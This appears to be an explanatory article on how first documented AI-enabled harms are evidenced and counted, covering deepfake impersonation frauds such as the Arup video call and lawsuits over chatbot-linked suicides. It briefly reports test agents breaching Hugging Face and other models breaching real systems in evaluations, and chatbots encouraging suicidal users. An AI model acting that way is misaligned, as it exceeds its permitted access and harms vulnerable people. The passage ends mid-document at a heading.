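# First documented AI-enabled harms and how they change risk assessment

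## What it means for an AI harm to be documented for the first time

Artificial intelligence can contribute to harm in two broad ways: a person uses an AI system to hurt somebody, or the system does damage that nobody intended. Researchers described many such harms years before anyone could point to a case. Then cases arrived. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent money to criminals after a video call full of deepfakes, meaning synthetic audio or video that imitates real people. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic described a hacking campaign that it said an AI system had mostly run. In 2026 test agents at OpenAI, another developer, attacked the company Hugging Face. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with limited human direction.)

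The first documented incident of an AI harm is the earliest publicly reported case, which may not be the first that occurred. Journalists, regulators and AI companies continue to cite such cases as evidence of how large a risk is. How well a case supports such a claim depends on its public evidence, which often covers less than the headline suggests.

### From prediction to measurement

People may have only predicted a harm, or they may have shown it in a laboratory, observed it in the world, or measured how often it occurs. Take voice cloning, in which software imitates a particular person's speech. The harm was only predicted while security researchers were warning that criminals might use cloned voices to request payments. It is shown in a laboratory once somebody clones a colleague's voice, with permission, and fools the accounts department. Researchers call this a proof of concept, meaning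 that it works but nobody built it to cause harm. The harm is observed in the world when a company loses money to such a fraud, and its rate is measured when somebody can state how many such frauds occur per million payments, or per thousand firms per year. These stages do not always come in order, since criminals can use a technique before researchers demonstrate it.

The step people most often skip is the one from observing a harm to measuring it. One verified case proves that a harm can happen. Estimating how often it happens requires a count of cases and a measure of exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred. Aviation has both, because deaths are counted and airlines know how many miles they fly. According to the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. A similar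 rate can't be calculated for voice-cloning harms over the phone, because nobody knows how many calls last year featured a cloned voice.

The count of cases is also unreliable because it depends on detection probability, the chance that someone notices a case, traces it to AI and makes it public. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) warn researchers that the database probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They write that it is not "a comprehensive denominator for risk rates", and an absence of records does not show that a country or sector has had no incidents.

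Automated collection does not solve this problem. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to identify AI harms in articles from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the daily total as around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 on average in another. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of what happens, and it does not independently verify the articles. A rise in the count could come from more harm, more use of AI or more reporters covering the subject.

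### Four links of evidence

Before anyone counts cases, there is the matter of whether a given report describes one. A complete report of an AI-enabled harm has to establish four things:

1. The event occurred.
2. AI was used.
3. AI made a difference.
4. Harm resulted.

The third link concerns the counterfactual contribution, which is what the AI added beyond what the same people could have done without it.

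Suppose a bookkeeper at a small furniture importer takes a call from a man who sounds exactly like the firm's owner. The real owner is on a flight. The caller wants €90,000 sent to a new supplier before the bank closes, and she sends it. The owner lands, calls the police, and tells a local newspaper that criminals cloned his voice with AI. In its headline, the newspaper calls the case the country's first AI voice fraud.

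Phone records show an eleven-minute call, and a bank statement shows the money leaving, so the report has solid evidence of the event and the harm. Nobody recorded the call, and the only evidence that AI was used is the bookkeeper's impression that the voice sounded right, which a decent mimic on a bad line could also have produced. A recording would help only to a degree, because Atherton and McGregor caution that a detection tool's output may not be enough to state as fact that material came from AI. A seized laptop with cloning software and clips of the owner's speeches on it would be much stronger evidence.

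Even the laptop would not show whether AI made a difference. Fraudsters tricked bookkeepers by email and telephone long before voice cloning. The caller may have been convincing because he had read the owner's email and knew about the flight and the supplier, in which case a plain message from the owner's account might have worked too. Evidence that the bookkeeper had refused two emailed requests that same month would greatly strengthen the case that the voice mattered.

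In a second version of the story, the police seize the laptop, recover the cloned audio and match it to the call, but a bank clerk stops the transfer. This version has strong evidence that AI was used and no financial loss. It is more useful than the first version to someone who wants to know whether criminals clone voices, though an insurer pricing fraud cover might learn more from the first.

Real records can be uneven in the same way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 200* concerns a 2019 call in which fraudsters "allegedly" used AI to imitate an executive's voice and demand €220,000 from a UK-based energy firm. The entry gives a precise sum but little detail about the technology, and it lists the software's developer as unknown. It relies on a single newspaper report.

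Compilers of incident records have to accept fewer than four complete links. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to judge whether the specific harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the AI system. This test combines the use of AI and its contribution to the harm, and it sets a fairly low bar, since the system need not be the sole or even the dominant cause. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) instead lists possible relationships between system and incident, including direct cause, contributing factor, human error and intentional misuse. The furniture fraud would fall under intentional misuse, a label that identifies the fraudster as the one at fault but leaves open how much the software helped him.

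### Incidents, hazards and near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on how to define an AI incident. The two definitions that matter most here come from the OECD and the AI Incident Database, and they differ on near misses.

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The listed harms are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and damage to property (including financial loss), communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident, and the category includes near misses.

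The AI Incident Database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system "is implicated". Its editors do not adjudicate every claim, so an adequately sourced allegation is enough. An event counts as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. The blocked transfer at the furniture importer would therefore be an incident in the database and a hazard under the OECD's definitions, so the two bodies could name different cases as the first.

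Both definitions require that something has happened. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls the database's definition "eventy" and describes a backlog of submissions that failed to meet it. The database now has a separate category, the issue, for harms that have not yet occurred or been detected. Editors normally classify laboratory demonstrations as issues.

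In practice, the labels are inconsistent. Researchers at New York University built PromptLock, a prototype of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for payment) that relies on language models. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* classifies it as a hazard, since no harm had occurred. The monitor's automatic classifier marked two of the five news articles under that entry as describing an incident, but the monitor uses the most common label when articles differ. In the OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt*, the monitor labels an attack that Google stopped as an incident, on the ground that only intervention averted the harm. That is hard to reconcile with Perset and Aranda's rule that near misses are hazards. Anyone who sorts such a list to find the earliest incident of a given kind will get a result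 that depends on these labels, including the questionable ones.

### First in which sense

"First" can mean first to occur, first detected or first published. If the gang behind the furniture fraud had already used the same method on two other firms that year, the furniture importer would be the third victim, even though its case was the first published. One of the earlier firms might never have noticed, because the payment looked like an ordinary supplier invoice. The other might have worked out what had happened and kept quiet to protect its reputation.

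The dates in public records mix these senses. Atherton and McGregor note that an incident, its discovery and its publication may be months or years apart. They tell editors to use the date of the harmful event where they can, then other dates such as that of a lawsuit or first report, and the publication date of the main source only as a last resort. The OECD's reporting framework does not make "date of first known occurrence" one of its seven mandatory fields. One disclosure can also lead to others, and the order of disclosures does not establish the order of events. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

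The evidence in a first report also depends on who makes it. Police take statements, obtain bank records and occasionally seize a suspect's computer. They can usually establish whether the event occurred and how much money was lost, but they learn about the software only if they catch somebody. Insurers see exact losses across many claims, so they can estimate a rate better than most. But they see only their own policyholders, have little reason to publish case files, and may pay the same claim whether the voice was synthetic or imitated by a person.

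Security firms examine the victim's machines or the malicious code, so they can show what a program does, but they often have to infer from its style whether an AI system wrote it. These firms also sell protection against the threats they announce, which is a reason to scrutinize their evidence, though not to dismiss it.

Only AI developers have the logs of what users typed and what their models produced. This makes them the best placed to establish that AI was used, but they are much worse placed to establish harm, because the logs cover only activity on their own service. Developers cannot see what people do with a competitor's model, or with one that criminals run on their own hardware, and outsiders can rarely check the logs. Atherton and McGregor observe that institutions can be authoritative about their own conduct while "remaining self-protective about responsibility".

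Courts can order most of these parties to hand over documents, and the opposing side can challenge the evidence. But courts get involved late, and they usually decide liability, so they may not examine what the AI contributed. Many disputes also settle, and when a company settles without admitting anything, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep describing the wrongdoing as alleged.

### Testing for harms, and choosing which ones

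Developers and outside evaluators also look for dangerous abilities directly, using structured tests called capability evaluations. One such test might check whether an AI system can break into a replica of a company network. These evaluations can support serious conclusions before the tested model has harmed anyone. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model.

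Evaluators have to choose among risk domains (classes of harm such as cyberattack, fraud or biological weapons). Each domain needs its own tasks, specialists and judgment about what score should cause alarm, and nobody has the staff to cover them all. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gave five criteria: a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) accordingly concentrated on three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

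OpenAI removed persuasion from the list, and Fortune (2025) reported objections from critics. The company now covers the topic again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, under a heading for harmful manipulation. It published that document in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The 2025 criteria may not last, since The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

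The phrase "net new" in those criteria distinguishes harms that could not have happened before from old harms that AI makes cheaper or larger. This distinction affects how to read any first case. OpenAI builds it into its thresholds: a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. Impersonation fraud is an old harm, so the first documented case with a cloned voice does not reveal a new kind of crime. It also cannot show whether such fraud will now become more common or cause bigger losses, which is the important question. With a new kind of harm, the fact that it happened at all is informative.

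Probability can measure how informative a report is. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a new piece of evidence. A likelihood ratio is how many times as probable that evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. The headline about the furniture importer has only a modest likelihood ratio for the claim that criminals clone voices, because the newspaper could have printed the same words about a skilled human mimic.

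## Impersonation fraud: the 2019 voice call and the 2024 Arup video call

The closest real counterpart to the furniture importer's case is a 2019 fraud, Incident 200 in the AI Incident Database. In March 2019, the chief executive of a UK energy firm took a call from a man he believed to be his boss, the head of the firm's German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 ($243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within an hour, and he did. Almost everything public about the case comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). The newspaper got most of its details from Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the victim's insurer, Euler Hermes, which declined to name either company.

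### The 2019 voice call

According to Kirsch, the fraudsters called three times. After the first payment went through, they called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the UK firm. They called a third time later that day, still posing as the German executive, and asked for a second payment. The UK executive refused because the reimbursement had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number. The first payment went from Hungary to Mexico and then to other places.

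The evidence for the fraud and the loss is reasonably good, since Euler Hermes covered the whole claim. The evidence that the fraudsters used AI is much thinner. The UK executive recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. Kirsch believed that the fraudsters had used commercial voice software, so he recorded himself with one such product and thought the copy sounded real.

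Kirsch's experiment is a small proof of concept that somebody could have cloned the voice with tools then on sale. The executive's testimony adds little evidence that anyone did. Like the bookkeeper's, it would be much the same if the caller had been a good mimic, so its likelihood ratio is close to one. The newspaper mentions no recording of the call, and nobody had a fraudster's computer to examine because the police investigation ended without a suspect.

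The story also does not explain how the fraudsters could have held a conversation in a cloned voice, which is harder than using one to deliver a prepared message. The Wall Street Journal could not establish whether they had used bots to respond to the executive's questions. The article's headline and first sentence nonetheless present the use of AI as fact, and only the fourth paragraph says more carefully that the fraudsters appear to have used it. Later writers have tended to repeat the headline version. For example, Khaleej Times' *Deepfake fraud* (2026) states without qualification that criminals used an AI-generated voice.

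Several officials told the Journal that this was the first cybercrime they had heard of in which criminals clearly used AI. But Philipp Amann, head of strategy at the cybercrime centre of Europol, the European police agency, said it was unclear whether this was the first such attack, because victims might not have reported earlier ones and the authorities might not have noticed the use of AI.

An unfamiliar phone number had eventually made the UK executive suspicious. Looking ahead, Irakli Beridze, who ran a United Nations centre on AI and robotics, asked readers to imagine a video call instead. If the caller had the chief executive's voice and familiar facial expressions, he said, "you wouldn't have any doubts at all."

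### The 2024 Arup video call

Fraudsters staged a call like that in January 2024, and their target was an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup. The most careful public account is the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply that the Secretary for Security gave to a legislator on 26 June 2024. The reply doesn't name the company, but the details match. The fraud went as follows:

1. The employee received a phishing email, meaning a message from someone posing as a trusted sender. The supposed sender was the chief financial officer at the UK head office, who invited him to a group video meeting about confidential transactions.
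2. In the meeting, the fake officer told him to make payments.
3. The fraudster ended the meeting under some pretext.
4. More payment instructions followed by instant message.
5. The employee authorised transfers to five local bank accounts and lost about HK$200 million ($25.6 million).

In a news agency report carried by Hong Kong Free Press, police said the money had gone out in 15 transfers by the time they heard about the fraud on 29 January. Everyone in the meeting except the employee was an imitation, and the fraudsters had taken their source material from YouTube. Arup's name became public only in May. *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) quotes an Arup spokesperson who confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. The employee discovered the fraud when he checked with head office, and about a week passed between the first contact and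 the company's inquiry.

Police also believed that the fraudsters had prerecorded the whole video, using public clips and recordings of the officer's voice, and that the employee never interacted with anyone on the screen. Police told reporters this shortly after the fraud, and the government repeated it in June.

Retellings usually leave out the police's belief that the video was a recording, and some contradict it. Lupa.cz's *Přesvědčit oběť, aby peníze poslala sama* (2026), a Czech article, describes the fake colleagues reacting to the employee's questions. Khaleej Times says every person on the call was a deepfake and does not mention a recording. The police account deserves more weight than the Czech one because police had access to the victim and gave the same description twice, months apart, but it is still a belief about an unsolved case. Neither the police nor Arup has published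 the video or a technical analysis of it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the picture was synthetic and how much was genuine footage with new sound.

Whether the video was recorded in advance affects what the Arup case shows about AI's abilities in early 2024. If the popular version were right, criminals could already run several convincing fake people at once, live, and have them answer an employee who knew the real ones. According to the police version, they could make a video in advance and play it to someone who didn't interrupt. That is much less impressive, though it was enough to steal HK$200 million.

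Still, the evidence that AI was used is stronger in the Arup case than in the 2019 case. The police and Arup both said the images and voices were fake, and a human mimic on a bad line cannot explain several familiar faces on a video call.

### What the video added to an ordinary fake-boss fraud

Fake-boss fraud has an older email version, which investigators call business email compromise. A fraudster fakes or imitates an email address and writes to an employee who can move money. Pindrop, which sells protection against voice fraud, described a case in which criminals used a fake email address to pose as a genuine supplier and, in the words of US Attorney Preet Bharara, "almost got away with $100 million", about four times what Arup lost. Authorities and a bank in Cyprus had already returned $74 million of the $100 million. Bharara left that office in 2017, so the case predates the 2019 voice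 call.

Impersonation fraud by phone doesn't need software either. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Recidivist Defendant Sentenced To Six Years In Prison For Orchestrating Million-Dollar Fraud* describes how Jonathan Ghertler impersonated senior leaders of two Manhattan investment firms and cost companies in their portfolios over $1 million. He also posed as a partner of a global law firm while on the phone with the federal agents investigating him. The prosecutors' summary doesn't mention a cloned voice.

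So Arup doesn't show that fraudsters need AI to steal a very large sum from a company. But there is some direct evidence on whether these fraudsters could have fooled this employee without it. Chen and Hu (2024) report in *Deep sham* that the employee doubted the first messages and that his suspicions waned once he saw the supposed chief financial officer and colleagues on screen. Lupa.cz writes that he took the email for phishing and sent nothing until after the meeting. His behavior resembles that of the bookkeeper who refuses two emailed requests before she gives in to a phone call. These accounts are the best available reason to think that the video made a difference.

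The evidence presumably rests on the employee's own memory, and a person who has just sent away HK$200 million has good reason to stress how convincing the fake was. A phone call in a decent imitation of the officer's voice, or from a supposed lawyer, could also have been enough to reassure him. The video was only part of the deception, because the fraudsters went back to text messages for the later instructions. By then they only needed the employee to keep trusting a decision he had already made.

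Hong Kong police described a second video fraud that used almost the same method as the Arup fraud but caused a loss about one-fiftieth as large. On 20 May 2024, an employee of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer at the UK head office, then joined a video meeting that lasted nearly 30 minutes. Police believed that the fraudster had altered public videos with deepfake technology and played them during the meeting. The fraudster told the employee to send nearly HK$4 million to one local account. The difference between the two losses suggests that the technology alone does not determine how much a victim loses.

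The difference in losses probably comes from how much money each employee could move and how long it took somebody to check. Arup's 15 transfers averaged about HK$13 million each, so a call to head office after the first one would have prevented most of the loss. In 2019 the UK executive stopped after one payment because a phone number looked suspicious. Santiago Pontiroli, a researcher at the security firm Acronis, made a similar point about Arup, telling Khaleej Times that timing and context mattered more than flawless technology.

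In November 2026, US prosecutors announced a much larger case that may eventually provide better evidence. They accuse three men of stealing more than $129 million from companies around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", but it describes the imitation of voices and faces. According to The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026), prosecutors allege that the group first sent an email that claimed to be from the victim company's chief executive, then used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face in a phone or video call. The fake executive allegedly referred the employee to a fake lawyer, who told the employee to pay.

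One of the three, Jacob Soall, allegedly played most of the UK lawyers. According to Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026), he kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", with lines to discourage victims from talking to their colleagues. The Pulse of NH's *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies* reports that the group also used AI to imitate lawyers' voices, so Soall may have combined the script with software. These are allegations, and the men were awaiting extradition in November. If the case goes to trial, the defence could challenge the evidence of AI use. Nobody outside the investigation was able to challenge that evidence for the 2019 call or for Arup.

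Even a conviction would not show how many of those victims would have paid without the cloned voice, but an experiment could. Researchers might send the same fake payment request to accounts staff at companies that had agreed to take part, by email alone for some, with a cloned voice for others and with a recorded video for the rest, then compare how many in each group tried to pay. The differences between the groups would estimate the effects of the fake voice and the fake video.

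### Three cases and a tenfold increase

Hong Kong's reputation for deepfake fraud is based on three recorded cases. Police had kept separate statistics on this kind of fraud since 2023, and three was their total as of 31 May 2024, according to the government's June 2024 reply.

| Case | Method | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Face-swapping in online loan applications | HK$200,000 | 0.1% |
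| January 2024 (Arup) | Recorded video meeting with fake executives | about HK$200 million | 97.9% |
| May 2024 | Video meeting with a fake finance chief | nearly HK$4 million | 2.0% |

Losses in the three Hong Kong deepfake fraud cases total about HK$204 million. The mean is about HK$68 million, although no single loss was close to that. The median is about HK$4 million, and without Arup the mean falls to HK$2.1 million. These averages give very different estimates of a typical loss, and three cases are too few to support any of them. The cases that become famous also tend to be unusually large.

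One of the three cases was a different kind of fraud. In August 2023, police arrested nine people whom they suspected of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for loans from finance companies. The fraudsters were trying to get past identity checks, rather than deceive an employee by impersonating a boss. Chen and Hu call the case "almost identical" to the video-meeting frauds, but their own account of it contradicts this. The government put the money "involved" at HK$200,000, which may include loans the group requested but never received. The case was also the first AI face-swapping case that Hong Kong police detected, so Arup wasn't the city's first deepfake fraud. Chen and Hu describe Arup more narrowly as the first local case in which several deepfake characters targeted a single victim.

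The losses in the American indictment are less lopsided. The Pulse of NH lists six victims, who lost between about $2.7 million and $11.6 million each. Their losses total $31.9 million, with a mean of $5.3 million and a median of $4.7 million. Arup lost more than twice as much as the largest of them. If the unnamed victims lost similar amounts, the $129 million would correspond to about 24 companies. Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands, which would put its success rate at around 1% or lower. But prosecutors may have named the victims with larger losses, in which case there were more victims and the success rate was higher.

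Tan Yueheng, the legislator who prompted the government's reply, had cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024. Police received only one of their three cases, the Arup case, in the first quarter of 2024, so their figures are inconsistent with a tenfold rise.

Chen and Hu trace the claim to Sumsub, an identity verification company that sells protection against the threat it reports. Its figure and the police count could both be accurate. A verification company can see fake faces that its customers' systems reject, including in attempts where nobody lost money, while police mostly hear from people who did. But a multiple is of little use without a starting number, because a rise from 2 attempts to 20 and one from 2,000 to 20,000 are both tenfold.

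Surveys give still higher figures. The research firm Gartner, cited by Help Net Security, found that 41% of chief information security officers reported at least one deepfake incident on an employee audio call in the previous 12 months, and 36% reported one on a video call. In a 2024 survey by the payments company Medius, cited by Khaleej Times, 53% of finance professionals said that deepfake scams had targeted them and 43% admitted falling victim. Many respondents probably counted suspicious calls and ordinary impersonation, since few companies can reliably tell whether a voice was synthetic. If anything close to 43% of finance staff had lost money to deepfakes, three police reports in a financial centre the size of Hong Kong would be a tiny fraction of the real number.

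The same police reply separately lists 21 online clips impersonating officials or celebrities that police identified or received reports of between November 2023 and May 2024. Members of the public reported 19 of them, and 20 of the 21 surfaced by the end of January 2024. Platforms removed all the clips at the request of police, who had received no report of anyone losing money as a direct result. Adding these clips to the fraud cases would raise the number of "deepfake incidents" from three to 24 without changing the known losses.

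### What Hong Kong counted afterwards

Lo later reported in *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* that police had arrested 27 people in a syndicate that used deepfakes to pose as attractive women on video calls. Its victims, in Hong Kong and several other places, lost HK$360 million. Counting this as a fourth case would reduce Arup's share of total losses from 98% to 35% and raise the median loss from HK$4 million to HK$102 million, though it's debatable whether it should count as one case, because the syndicate deceived many people. The Record, writing about the same period, reported that the United Nations had found more than ten sellers of deepfake software who advertised on Telegram specifically to criminal groups in Southeast Asia.

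The largest single fraud in Hong Kong in the first nine months of 2025 involved a deepfake. According to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*, fraudsters imitated an acquaintance of the victim and diverted HK$145 million in virtual assets. That was about 2.6% of the HK$5.64 billion lost in the 32,142 frauds police recorded in those nine months.

Arup's loss was a similar share of its year's total, roughly 2%. The Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*, a police publication, puts losses from all deception in 2024 at about HK$9.2 billion, across more than 44,000 cases. Arup's share is very large for one case, but other frauds accounted for the rest of the losses. In 2025 losses fell to about HK$8.1 billion and the number of cases fell by 2.9%, the first decline after several years of increases.

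The most recent figure for deepfake-related scams comes from the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026), a government paper for a meeting on 13 July. It states that police recorded no such scams from January to May 2026, and 11,565 technology crimes in the same months.

Zero recorded cases in five months is weaker evidence of a decline than it looks. Three cases in the 17 months to May 2024 is a rate of about 0.9 per five months. If cases arrived independently at that steady rate, police would record none in about 41% of five-month periods. Large deepfake frauds continued after May 2024, so the real rate may have been higher, which would make zero recorded cases somewhat more surprising.

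The count of deepfakes also depends on how they are defined. In its 2024 reply, the government described deepfakes as the use of deep learning to synthesise images. Taken literally, that excludes fraud that relies only on a cloned voice, such as the 2019 call. It perhaps also excludes the case in TechRadar's *‘Do not blindly trust voice messages’*, in which criminals reportedly used AI voice notes to impersonate a Hong Kong man's father and took $1.27 million. The count also misses other uses of AI. TVB News' *HK logs 20,000 scam cases in Jan-Jun, totalling $3.5bn* (2026) reports that investment fraudsters usually use AI-generated advertisements and websites. Investment fraud accounted for about HK$1.66 billion of losses in the first half of 2026, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of that fraudsters stole with the help of AI material.

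Two days after the July meeting, another legislator asked how many blackmail cases since 2025 had involved AI-generated text, images, audio or video. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11* reports 2,143 blackmail cases in total from January 2025 to May 2026 but does not count those involving AI separately. The government's stated reason was that AI is "merely one of the tools or means" of committing blackmail, not a separate category of crime.

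That is a sensible way to organise criminal law, since the maximum sentence for blackmail is 14 years whatever tools the blackmailer uses. But a deepfake is also only a tool for fraud, and police have counted deepfake frauds separately since 2023. The paper for the July meeting lists 1,630 "naked chat" cases over the same 17 months, in which blackmailers threaten people with intimate footage. Software can now fabricate such footage, but the published figures don't show how many of these cases involved fabrication. The number could be anywhere from zero to hundreds.

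### Arrests, recoveries and new rules

Nobody appears to have been caught for the Arup fraud. Shortly after it came to light, RTTNews' *Hong Kong-Based Multinational Company Loses $25 Mln In Deepfake Scam* reported six arrests, but police told the news agency AFP that they had made none. The investigation was still open in June 2024, and Lupa.cz wrote in 2026 that police had apparently still not identified the perpetrators. The American indictment does not name Arup as a victim, and prosecutors say that scheme began in July 2024, six months after the Hong Kong call. Neither the June 2024 reply nor Arup's public statement mentions any recovered money.

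Police changed their advice to the public, recommending that people ask anyone on a video call to turn their head, test them with questions, and phone to verify any request for money. A recording like the one police described would fail the first two checks. Phoning a known number works against any impersonators, whether or not they use AI, and a check with head office finally exposed the Arup fraud.

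Institutions have moved more slowly. In May 2026 the police and Cyberport, a Hong Kong technology hub, set up a joint laboratory with one project on anti-deepfake technology. The government paper that announced it doesn't mention Arup. In June 2024 a subcommittee of the Law Reform Commission was about to study older crimes that computers make easier. In July 2026 it was still studying them and had not yet consulted the public. There is no clear public example of a bank regulator changing a rule, or an AI evaluator changing a test, and giving Arup as the reason.

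## Chatbots and suicide: from single deaths to standard tests

Developers changed their safety tests after a series of deaths linked to chatbots, although the deaths were probably not the only reason. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add two subjects to the standard tests it runs on new models. Two months earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old had sued the company over his suicide. A Belgian newspaper had reported a similar death in March 2023, but that report had little visible effect on how anyone tested chatbots.

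### The Belgian report

The newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties with two young children had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. He used it through the app Chai, and it ran on GPT-J, an open-source language model. According to Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven*, his widow said anonymously that she was convinced he would still be alive if it weren't for Eliza. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* dates the first signs of trouble to about two years earlier, long before the conversations began, when he became very anxious about the environment.

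La Libre had read the chat logs, which showed the chatbot encouraging him when he expressed suicidal thoughts (The Markup, *In AI We Don't Trust*, 2023). This is fairly good evidence that he used an AI system and that it responded badly. The evidence that the chatbot contributed to his death is his widow's belief that it did. She knew him far better than any outside expert could, but she could not observe what he would have done without Eliza.

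Some retellings stated her belief as fact. The OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), an entry in its automated monitor, attributes the claim to the widow in its summary, but its explanation of the label treats the death as a direct result of the chatbot's use. The entry also names GPT-J in one place and describes a "ChatGPT-based chatbot" in another. The Brussels Times' headline also blames OpenAI's ChatGPT, but the article correctly identifies the model as EleutherAI's GPT-J.

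Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, spoke with the family and called the death "a grave precedent that must be taken very seriously". There is no clear public example of a large AI developer citing this case as its reason for adding a test.

### The Setzer and Raine lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after developing a deep relationship with chatbots on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Her main allegations were that Character.AI lacked safety measures that would have kept her son out of an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, and that it responded inadequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

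According to court documents, Setzer was messaging a chatbot moments before his death. The timing alone is weak evidence of cause, because many teenagers use chatbots often. Duffy cites a Pew Research Center study in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they used them daily. The chatbot's messages to him matter more, and a trial could have examined them in detail.

Garcia's case will probably not go to trial. In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle it and four others on undisclosed terms. The settlements still needed court approval, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. Settling doesn't show whether the companies expected to lose or wanted to avoid the cost of a trial, so Garcia's account of what caused her son's death remains an allegation.

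Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April, aged 16. His parents brought claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it took care (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). They presented chat logs and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and validated his most harmful thoughts, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

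According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued in a November filing that a full reading of the chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused the death. The company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described risk factors going back years before he first used it. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI accused the parents of quoting the logs selectively. The logs OpenAI cites are under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's reading.

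Both sides could be quoting accurately, since a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in other messages. A long history of suicidal thoughts doesn't show that the answers made no difference, because it could have made Raine more vulnerable to them. Complete logs would establish what ChatGPT wrote, but not what he would have done without it, which is what the two sides disagree about.

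Judges have so far dealt mainly with procedure. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge ordered 13 suits against OpenAI to be coordinated at the start of 2026. Raine is among them, according to the court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). A federal judge later let a separate suit over a murder-suicide go ahead, rejecting OpenAI's argument that it was too similar to a case in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Neither judge ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to a death.

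More suits have followed, and in July 2026 plaintiffs' lawyers told the San Francisco court that the number could rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight state attorneys general sued in October. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A state might win on that charge without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so a verdict against OpenAI could leave the question of causation unresolved.

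The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of the number of deaths. Bernard and Hendrix list 13 complaints from two days in October, one of which is a proposed class action about the collection of children's data. In another, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. He survived, and Hindustan Times reports that prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

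### Why the response to Raine was different

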